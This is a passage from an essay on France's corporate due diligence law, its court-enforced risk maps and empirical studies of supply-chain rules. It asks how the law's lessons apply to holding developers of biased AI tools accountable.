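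Studies that measured what happened to people provide better evidence, although neither of the two below tested the French law. The first suggests that a due diligence law can change conduct and still do harm. In 2010 the United States required listed companies to investigate whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups profited from mining. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (Parker, Foltz and Elsea, 2016) compared infant deaths in villages near the affected mines with those elsewhere, before and after the law. It estimated that the law increased the probability of infant death near the mines by at least 143%. Many buyers had simply stopped buying from the region, so families lost income. The Congolese government also suspended mining there for several months, and the effect of that suspension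 is hard to separate completely from the effect of the law.

Those buyers had removed the risk to themselves. A lender that fears claims over a biased credit model could do the same if it stopped lending in the districts where the model makes most of its mistakes.

The second study is more encouraging. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Laura Boudreau worked with 29 clothing companies that bought from factories in Bangladesh. Local law required the factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many committees did little in practice. Boudreau randomly chose in which of 84 factories the buyers would enforce this rule. Compliance rose and measures of safety improved slightly, with no sign that workers lost wages or jobs. The buyers stayed with the factories, made one specific demand and checked whether it was met. The effects were still small, though they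 were larger in factories that were already well managed.

### Keeping the map apart from the legal bill

Damages protect people by raising the pass-through rate. This makes their harm another cost to the company, which can reduce that cost without reducing the harm. The settlement at the Flormar factory is an example, whatever the reasons for it. Awards of €8,000 to each of the 72 workers who signed would have totaled €576,000.

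Damages may also be too small to change what developers do. Suppose six of the 600 people wrongly rejected by the sorting tool each won €8,000. The developer would pay €48,000, slightly less than the €50,000 it would cost to change the setting and halve the number of wrongful rejections. If it considered only the damages, it would not change the setting.

An injunction under the French law does not depend on what a harm would cost the company, because the court compares the risk map with the serious harm that the company's activities could do to people. La Poste had to redo its map although it paid no damages and faced no daily penalty. A company can lose such a case for leaving a harm off its map, even if it correctly calculated that the harm would never cost it anything.

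A company can lose in court for leaving a risk off its map, as Yves Rocher did, or for making its entries too general to be useful, as La Poste did. This makes it risky to have lawyers write the map defensively, even though each risk it names could later serve as proof that the company knew. Listing every conceivable harm does not help much either, since the courts also expect a ranking by severity. That leaves naming the worst harms precisely and acting on them. A company may still bet that nobody will sue, and so far it would usually have been right, since 11 of about 280 companies have been taken to court.

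Outsiders challenging an AI system would need to read the map while the system is still in use, and to test the system, or they will fail as SNCF's unions did. They would also need a decision within months. BAFA's intervention at Gräfenhausen suggests that an agency can move that fast, and the French courts have shown that a private claimant can keep going when a government has lost interest. An AI law could provide for both fast agency intervention and private claims.

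Old copies of the map are also useful. If the entry for career gaps disappeared after the developer settled with the rejected applicants, anyone with last year's copy could ask whether the tool had changed.
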